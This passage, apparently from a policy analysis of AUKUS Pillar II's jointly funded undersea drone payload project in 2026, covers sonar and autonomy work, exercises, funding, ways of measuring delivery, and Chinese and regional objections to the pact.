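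The method requires the navigation system to track the sonar's path over the whole 30 m to within a small fraction of a wavelength, in this case a couple of millimetres. The vehicle must also move slowly enough to leave no gaps between pings. With a row of elements 1 m long, it can advance about half a metre per ping. An echo from 200 m takes 0.27 seconds to return, which limits the vehicle to just under 2 m per second.

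Much less is public about the other two payloads. "Deployable" suggests that the UUV releases the sensor and leaves it behind. Such a sensor could do the work of a sonobuoy without a patrol aircraft, whose presence would reveal the surveillance. An effector acts on a target, and a "non-kinetic" one does so without impact or explosion. This one might be a jammer or a decoy, but the published description is too brief to tell. Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's special representative on AUKUS, described all three as sensor payloads, although the term fits the effector poorly.

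### Autonomy under water

A submerged UUV has no satellite navigation and little radio contact, so it has to estimate its own position and carry on when it can't receive instructions. In July the Australian Department of Defence (2026) announced A$6.2 million in contracts for BAE Systems Australia, L3Harris Integrated Mission Systems Australia and Mission Systems. The companies are working on navigational data for undersea vehicles and on communication between the vehicles and command systems. The department tied the contracts to the signature project and expected demonstrations by the end of 2026.

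Britain divided £3 million among four winners of its part of the same innovation competition, according to the UK government's announcement, *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. One winner, Decision Analysis Services, has written software that lets undersea vehicles coordinate their tasks with less direction from a command centre. Another, SEA, uses data about the water to predict how well acoustic messages will travel, according to Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026).

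The fact sheet does not mention AI, so it is harder to establish how much of it the payloads will contain. The British payloads are supposed to classify threats as well as detect them, and the partners' software for the P-8A aircraft already uses AI to identify submarines in sonobuoy data. Similar software could sort a UUV's sonar contacts, but the public descriptions do not show whether the new payloads will have it. Inside Unmanned Systems expects the payloads to include mines and torpedoes, under human control. The fact sheet also lists offensive payloads, but contains no rule on who would authorise their use.

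### Exercises and national programmes, March to October

The partners ran several Pillar II exercises in 2026. In March they trialled drones on Salisbury Plain in England and exchanged data through a shared command hub, according to the Australian Department of Defence. Most of the year's other publicised exercises were at sea.

Exercise Lanternfish lasted six weeks and took place in Virginia, Washington and waters off southwestern Australia. According to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech* (2026), British teams used a VideoRay Defender, a remotely operated mine-hunting vehicle, and a Teledyne Gavia, an autonomous vehicle that can carry different sensors. Both were existing products, and the exercise did not test a finished payload from the signature project. It was still useful for developing common procedures for monitoring cables and other seabed equipment.

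In July the partners tested more undersea equipment in Hawaii during the Rim of the Pacific exercise. Australia also sent its support vessel ADV Guidance to Pearl Harbor for Pillar II trials, as Naval Today's *Australia and US test subsea and seabed warfare capabilities* (2026) reported in August.

By October, Australia had named supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones as examples of payloads that Ghost Shark, Speartooth and the uncrewed surface vessel Bluebottle could carry (Australian Defence Ministers, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, 2026). Less than five months earlier, Marles had declined to say whether the payloads included offensive equipment. He now said that work behind the scenes allowed the government to "be more open".

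The Australian payloads appear to be a national project, separate from the jointly funded one. The government said they met the Australian navy's requirements and that the announcement "complements" the signature project. Marles blurred this distinction in the same release by referring to payload development "under AUKUS Pillar II". The release does not make clear whether British or American vehicles will be able to carry the payloads.

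Australia planned to take some of these payloads to Maritime Big Play Pacific, an exercise off San Diego later that month. Britain led the anti-submarine part and contributed 13 uncrewed surface vehicles, four underwater gliders and two practice targets from six industry partners. SEA and Decision Analysis Services also demonstrated their products. Naval Today's report does not mention a payload from one country working on another country's UUV, which is the most important thing for the signature project to demonstrate.

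The amounts of money also need separating, because ministers often announced national and joint spending together.

| Amount | Purpose | Relation to the signature project |
|---|---|---|
| About A$80 million | Australia's contribution | Part of the project |
| More than £150 million | Britain's contribution | Part of the project |
| No public figure | US contribution | Part of the project |
| A$6.2 million | Communications and navigation contracts | Pillar II competition, in support of the project |
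| £3 million | Awards to three British companies and one American | Pillar II competition, announced alongside the project |
| Up to A$5.8 billion over a decade | Australian uncrewed undersea warfare, including A$1.7 billion for Ghost Shark vehicles | National programme |

Australia's A$80 million contribution to the joint project equals about 1.4% of its national programme. The contribution is not for buying vehicles, so the payloads will depend on the national programme for them.

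### Measuring the time to delivery

In late 2026, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published two quite different proposals for judging AUKUS. In one, *Undersea power*, John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen argued that what the partnership builds matters more than when it arrives. They proposed judging AUKUS by whether Australia has more capable people, industry and technology than it would have had without it. By that standard, a common control system could be worth more than the first sonar, because later payloads could use it too.

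In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published on 3 December 2026, Bryce Barros set a stricter test for Pillar II than the number of trials. He would measure how well equipment performs against requirements the partners have agreed, and how long they take to get from an agreed need to first fielding. He also wants the partners to start with a shared military problem and check whether existing equipment or better cooperation could solve it before they develop something new.

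That first step complicates the case for new payloads to protect cables, because Marles had told the Dialogue that the technology for tracking ships already existed and that governments lacked the political will to share information. The case for new payloads is stronger in anti-submarine warfare, where tracking surface ships is little help.

A first delivery in 2027 would come seven to nineteen months after the May 2026 announcement, which is very fast for military equipment. But it would come between five and a little over six years after September 2021, when the leaders put undersea capabilities on their original list. The shorter count leaves out the work each country had already done, while the longer one starts from a broad heading, well before the partners had publicly agreed on a particular need.

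Outsiders cannot yet judge the sonar's performance. The partners have not published requirements such as how small an object it must identify, or from what distance. By early December 2026 they had not announced a delivery, though none was yet due.

The definition of fielding also matters. If the Royal Navy received one British sonar in December 2027, the ministers could say that they had met their date. An Australian crew using that sonar on a Ghost Shark would be much better evidence that Pillar II works. American equipment may face a further delay because the US licence exemption still excluded classified UUV payloads when the ministers met in May. Unless Washington changes the exclusion list, Australia will need a licence before it can fit one of those payloads.

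## Chinese objections and regional reactions, 2021 to 2026

Chinese officials have opposed AUKUS since the week the three leaders announced it. Zhao Lijian, then a foreign ministry spokesman, said the submarine deal had damaged regional peace, intensified an arms race and undermined efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, as Yeo (2021) reported in *What are the regional reactions to the new US-UK-Australia security pact?*

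By 2025 China's Foreign Ministry had a standard answer to questions about AUKUS. When Reuters asked in June whether China welcomed the Pentagon's review of the pact, spokesman Lin Jian said China opposed "manufacturing bloc confrontation" and anything that raised the risk of nuclear proliferation or worsened an arms race. He described the pact as cooperation on nuclear submarines "and other cutting-edge military technologies" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 12, 2025*, 2025). His colleague Guo Jiakun used almost the same words in October, after President Trump backed the pact, TRT World reported.

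Beijing therefore includes Pillar II in its opposition to AUKUS, but neither spokesman objected to a particular technology. Their complaint about nuclear proliferation does not apply to sonar or drone software, but their complaints about dividing the region and speeding up an arms race could well apply to a technology programme.

### Nuclear fuel

Australia has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons. The AUKUS submarines' reactors will run on weapons-grade uranium. China Daily's *Australia should withdraw from AUKUS* (2026) argued that supplying this uranium to a country that has made this promise would undermine the treaty and set a dangerous precedent.

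James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out in 2021 that the NPT does not forbid countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring nuclear-powered submarines. But he called one of the inspection rules a "huge loophole", Yeo reported. The rule lets a government withdraw nuclear material from international safeguards for military uses other than weapons. Another country could claim to need uranium for a submarine, withdraw it and secretly make a bomb. Even if Australia kept all its promises, a less trustworthy government could still cite the precedent.

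Jin Yinan, a military expert quoted in China Military Online's *With US, UK deploying nuclear submarines to Australia* (2026), said that Australia would master so much nuclear technology by acquiring the submarines that this was itself proliferation. He dismissed the partners' argument that Australia would not learn to enrich uranium because Britain and the United States would do the enrichment. This is a very broad use of "proliferation", since running a reactor does not teach a navy to build a warhead.

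Jin also argued that AUKUS had encouraged Japanese politicians who want nuclear submarines. There is some evidence of Japanese interest. According to China Net's *国防部新闻发言人张晓刚就近期涉军问题答记者问* (2026), a reporter at a Chinese defence ministry briefing in June 2026 said that Japan's ruling party had approved draft proposals for missile-carrying submarines with "next-generation" propulsion. It is much harder to establish whether the party would have proposed them without AUKUS.

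Chinese officials have used the nuclear argument against Pillar II anyway. In early 2024, Australian officials briefed their New Zealand counterparts on Pillar II. The next day, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang said that AUKUS had undermined the non-proliferation regime and set off arms races. He urged "the parties" not to go further down a "wrong and dangerous path" that would harm their own security, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Wrong path’: China warns New Zealand over Aukus security cooperation*.

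New Zealand was asking about the non-nuclear work, so the proliferation charge was largely irrelevant. Beijing could argue at most that a new member of Pillar II would lend political support to the whole pact, including the submarines. Military contacts between China and New Zealand continued despite the dispute, and their armed forces held their thirteenth strategic dialogue in China on 8 June 2026, according to China's defence ministry (2026).

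### "Small circles" at the Dialogue

China's main objection to AUKUS in Singapore has been that it is a bloc. In 2022 a Chinese official replied to Lloyd Austin's speech by listing AUKUS, the Quad and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and asking what to call this "other than confrontation", according to Asia News Network's *Austin criticises China’s ‘aggressive’ approach in Indo-Pacific, warns of Ukraine-like chaos*. The next day, Defence Minister Wei Fenghe called America's Indo-Pacific strategy an attempt to build "an exclusive small group", according to Radio Free Asia's *U.S. attempting to ‘hijack countries in our region’ to target China*. He said such groups would split the region, and Brookings' *America and China present dueling narratives at Shangri-La Dialogue* gives AUKUS and the Quad as examples of what he meant.

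Marles told a Chinese delegate that same weekend that AUKUS was not a new NATO. But in 2023 Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, said that pushing for "NATO-like" alliances in the Asia-Pacific was a way of "kidnapping" countries there, according to DW's *China says it seeks dialogue with US, but warns over Taiwan*. He also warned against "small cliques" without naming a country, according to an AFP report in The Malaysian Insight.

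Marles gave his fullest answer on the last day of the 2023 Dialogue. He said some people framed AUKUS and the Quad as "blocism" that diminished ASEAN, but that ASEAN was Australia's "first model for cooperative security" because no other body brought together the states needed for a lasting balance in the region. Smaller groups could complement it, he said, as the Five Power Defence Arrangements had since 1971. AUKUS had an even narrower role as "a capability and technology partnership" and would not seek ASEAN's "normative functions", by which Marles meant setting the region's rules of conduct.

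This is a good answer to the fear that AUKUS will replace ASEAN, but it does much less to address Li's worry about confrontation. Three countries can change the military balance without writing rules for their neighbours, and Marles himself had presented AUKUS as a contribution to that balance.

Pillar II is also exclusive because the American licence exemption covers only the three partners. Admitting more countries to the technology work, as Marles has offered to do, would make it less exclusive. But Beijing might see a wider network of American partners sharing military technology as more of a bloc than the original three.

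Dong Jun, who led the Chinese delegation in 2024, said that China would not let "any country or any force" create conflict in the region, according to the Hong Kong Herald's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). A Chinese delegate made a more searching challenge from the floor that year, suggesting to Marles that the rules he was defending might only express the security concerns of "small groups" and military alliances, at other countries' expense. The delegate asked, in effect, how Marles could persuade anyone else that these were the real rules.

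The delegate did not mention AUKUS, and neither did Marles in his reply. He said that all of Australia's relationships had to support the rules-based order and that ASEAN was the cornerstone of the regional system. He accepted that governments would sometimes disagree about what the rules were, and pointed to international arbitration and dialogue as ways to settle such disagreements, according to the Australian Department of Defence. Arbitration is little use for deciding how closely three countries may integrate their undersea drones, though it can help with a disputed reef, where the law of the sea applies.

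Such exchanges have since become rarer because China sends fewer senior people. Dong stayed away in 2025, when Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng of the National Defense University led the delegation. Dong was absent again in 2026, when the delegation consisted mainly of military academics. Marles called this a missed opportunity, as Reuters reported in *China’s low-key presence at Asia defence forum a lost opportunity, Australia says* (2026).

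One of the academics, Major General Meng Xiangqing, told a panel that arms control was badly eroded and that its "guardrails" had collapsed, according to the Hong Kong Herald. Marles had told the Dialogue much the same thing a year earlier. But Meng was talking about nuclear weapons, and he put the main responsibility for disarmament on the country with the largest arsenal. He was also in no position to negotiate. Hegseth, Marles and Healey announced the undersea project that weekend, and no Chinese minister was at the Dialogue to question them about it.

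### Who is racing whom

Much of China's build-up came before AUKUS, which counts against the idea that the pact started an arms race. In October 2019, almost two years before the AUKUS announcement, China paraded a large UUV, the HSU001, through Beijing and showed the DF-17 hypersonic missile for the first time. In September 2025 it showed bigger undersea drones, including one labelled AJX002. The AUKUS partners announced their first jointly funded UUV project almost nine months later.

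China's crewed submarine fleet is growing quickly too. Its shipyards launched between 15 and 20 submarines in about five years, according to the Hong Kong Herald's *Chinese military expands its underwater predator fleet*. Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, of US naval intelligence, expected the fleet to grow from more than 60 boats to about 70 by 2027. Brookes works for a rival navy, but analysts can check the launches against satellite images of the shipyards. Submarines take years to design and build, so work on many of these must have begun before AUKUS was announced in September 2021.

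This makes it implausible that AUKUS began the arms race, but it could still be speeding it up. Marles's own argument that unexplained build-ups lead neighbours to arm suggests as much, because China may also respond to Australia's build-up. The two governments describe much the same cycle but disagree about who is to blame.

The allies are contributing to the cycle, but Australia funds most of its undersea drones through its national programme. The sums publicly pledged to the signature project are small compared with the cost of a submarine fleet and seem unlikely to change Chinese planning by themselves.

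The equipment's capabilities could matter more than its cost. Better submarine-hunting sensors, shared by three navies, would make Chinese submarines easier to find. Some of those submarines carry nuclear missiles, and China relies on them being hard to destroy. If it thought they were becoming vulnerable, it might build more of them, or quieter ones. Lin and Guo did not make this argument, although it would connect their accusation of an arms race to Pillar II far more closely than their standard wording does. To show that this is happening, they would need to identify a Chinese programme that grew because of AUKUS, and the Chinese government has little incentive to publish such evidence.

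Marles's proposed remedy is "strategic reassurance", which he called for in 2023 and again in a Reuters interview on the eve of the 2026 Dialogue. He said in 2023 that Australia was trying to be as open as possible. Its diplomats had briefed other governments when it published a major defence review that April.

China explains its own military programmes in very general terms. In June 2026 a reporter asked Zhang about a report by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that China was expanding its hypersonic arsenal and could strike Australia more easily. Zhang replied that China's defence policy was defensive and its forces were not aimed at any country. At the same briefing, answering a question about Japan that also raised China's own openness, he said that China publishes its defence budget every year, has reported its spending to the United Nations since 2008 and has long spent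 less than 1.5% of its economic output on defence. Another reporter asked why state television had just shown a DF-17 launch for the first time. Zhang linked the footage to the missile force's sixtieth anniversary and advised against reading too much into it, according to China Net.

Australia cannot tell from a budget total what the missiles are for, but Marles had been similarly vague about the AUKUS payloads only weeks earlier. The Global Times' *Why ASEAN won’t buy Australian defence chief’s claims on Chinese military* (2026) accused him of "blatant double standards" after he again criticised China's build-up at ASEAN defence meetings that October. The charge is partly fair on the payloads but less fair to Australia's policy as a whole, since Marles took reporters' questions about his plans in Singapore, while China's defence minister did not attend.

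### Beijing and the undersea project

The Chinese government said little about the signature project in the weeks after its announcement. Two days after the announcement, Lin answered a question about a speech at the Dialogue by Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi. Lin accused Japan of military expansion and did not mention AUKUS, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 1, 2026* (2026). The next day, Mao Ning attacked the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, for remarks he had made in Singapore, and then criticised Japan's looser rules on arms exports, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 2, 2026* (2026).

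The defence ministry followed the same pattern. On 9 June, Zhang discussed Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, including what Hegseth had left out about Taiwan in his Singapore speech. On 25 June he took many more questions. AUKUS did not come up on either day. Spokespeople mostly answer what reporters ask, so this is weak evidence that Beijing did not care, but it does show that the project was a minor issue compared with China's disputes with Japan and the Philippines.

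The military newspaper China National Defence News responded more directly. In *“奥库斯”核潜艇计划生变*, Wang Chengwen (2026) wrote that the partners had offered the project as compensation for changing the submarine plan. Most of the article was about submarines: their price, the slow pace of American shipyards and public unease in Australia. Wang also made the common mistake of saying that the partners would develop the vehicles themselves.

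The claim about compensation is doubtful. The two announcements came together, but the ministers had been discussing joint projects since at least December 2025.

Wang also reported that commentators thought UUVs would turn the seabed into a high-risk battlefield where misjudgement and conflict became more likely. This concern, one of the few Chinese objections aimed at the technology itself, deserves more attention. A navy that finds a foreign UUV beside a cable may not be able to tell whether the vehicle is inspecting the cable or preparing to cut it. There is no crew to question, and the owner may be unable to call the vehicle back quickly. China's large UUVs pose the same problem. Both sides would benefit from agreed signals or distances, but Wang did not propose any.

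In November, Chinese media returned to the submarines. Xinhua's *Inquiry urges Australian gov't to terminate AUKUS pact* (2026) reported that an independent inquiry had called AUKUS the worst defence decision an Australian government had ever made and recommended ending Pillar I immediately. The inquiry, led by Peter Garrett, a former Australian minister, and Chris Barrie, a former head of the defence force, received more than 1,000 submissions. The next day, 5 November, a China Daily editorial called on Australia to leave AUKUS altogether. It mentioned cyber and quantum technology once, as background, and did not name Pillar II. It argued that Washington was creating bloc confrontation "through nuclear submarine cooperation" but did not apply this argument to the technology work, although this is the argument that best fits that work.

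The article with Jin's comments appeared on China Military Online on 17 November, after the partners announced the deployment of the American submarine USS Colorado to Australia. It did not discuss Pillar II. The site had translated it from a Chinese broadcaster and added a note that the opinions were not necessarily its own, so it is better evidence of what Chinese commentators say than of government policy.

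### Southeast Asia, Japan and the Pacific

China Military Online also claimed that AUKUS had alarmed many of Australia's neighbours, but did not name them. Australia's neighbours responded in different ways from the beginning.

In September 2021, Indonesia's foreign ministry said it was watching the submarine decision cautiously, expressed concern about an arms race and reminded Australia of its non-proliferation commitments. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, told Scott Morrison he hoped AUKUS would contribute constructively to regional peace. Japan welcomed the pact, but Yeo noted that its official account of a call between the two foreign ministers left out the submarines.

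Malaysia and the Philippines disagreed about AUKUS. Ismail Sabri Yaakob, then Malaysia's prime minister, warned that it could set off a nuclear arms race and provoke other powers in the South China Sea. The Philippine foreign secretary, Teodoro Locsin, thought a stronger Australia would help restore the balance of power. Both countries belong to ASEAN, so Beijing and Canberra each simplify when they speak of what ASEAN wants. The Global Times relied on a Chinese professor, Yu Lei, for its claim that small military groups would not win Southeast Asia's support.

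Some governments have changed their positions since then. The Indonesian president's later call for AUKUS to be the region's partner is more accommodating than the 2021 statement but still sets a condition. Japan has gone much further, from welcoming AUKUS diplomatically to taking part in an undersea communications trial. The Philippines now works with Australia, Japan and the United States in a group known as the Squad, which shows how close it has become to the AUKUS countries but does not establish the Philippine government's view of Pillar II.

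Pacific island leaders objected to AUKUS because of the region's nuclear history and a lack of consultation. Taneti Maamau, the president of Kiribati, said in 2021 that the submarines put the region at risk. Britain and the United States had tested nuclear weapons in what is now his country, and he thought Australia should have raised the plan with its neighbours first. Manasseh Sogavare, then prime minister of Solomon Islands, told his parliament in 2022 that he had learned of AUKUS from the media. He was defending his own security agreement with China at the time, which gave him a reason to mention AUKUS, but Maamau had made a similar complaint about consultation.

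Most governments responded to the submarines or to the pact as a whole, so these reactions are poor evidence of the region's views on Pillar II. A government could dislike naval reactors and still want better sensors to watch its own waters. Japan's participation is the clearest sign of support for the technology work, but Japan is a close American ally with a large defence industry, so we can infer little from it about the views of Indonesia or Kiribati.

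Protecting seabed cables may be easier for such countries to support. In May 2026, the same month as the AUKUS announcement, seventeen countries reached an agreement on protecting seabed infrastructure. At least fourteen of them are outside AUKUS. A government can join this kind of agreement without endorsing nuclear-powered submarines or meeting American rules on sharing weapons technology. Wide membership also helps with tracking ships that damage cables, since a ship may pass through several countries' waters and those countries have to share what they see.
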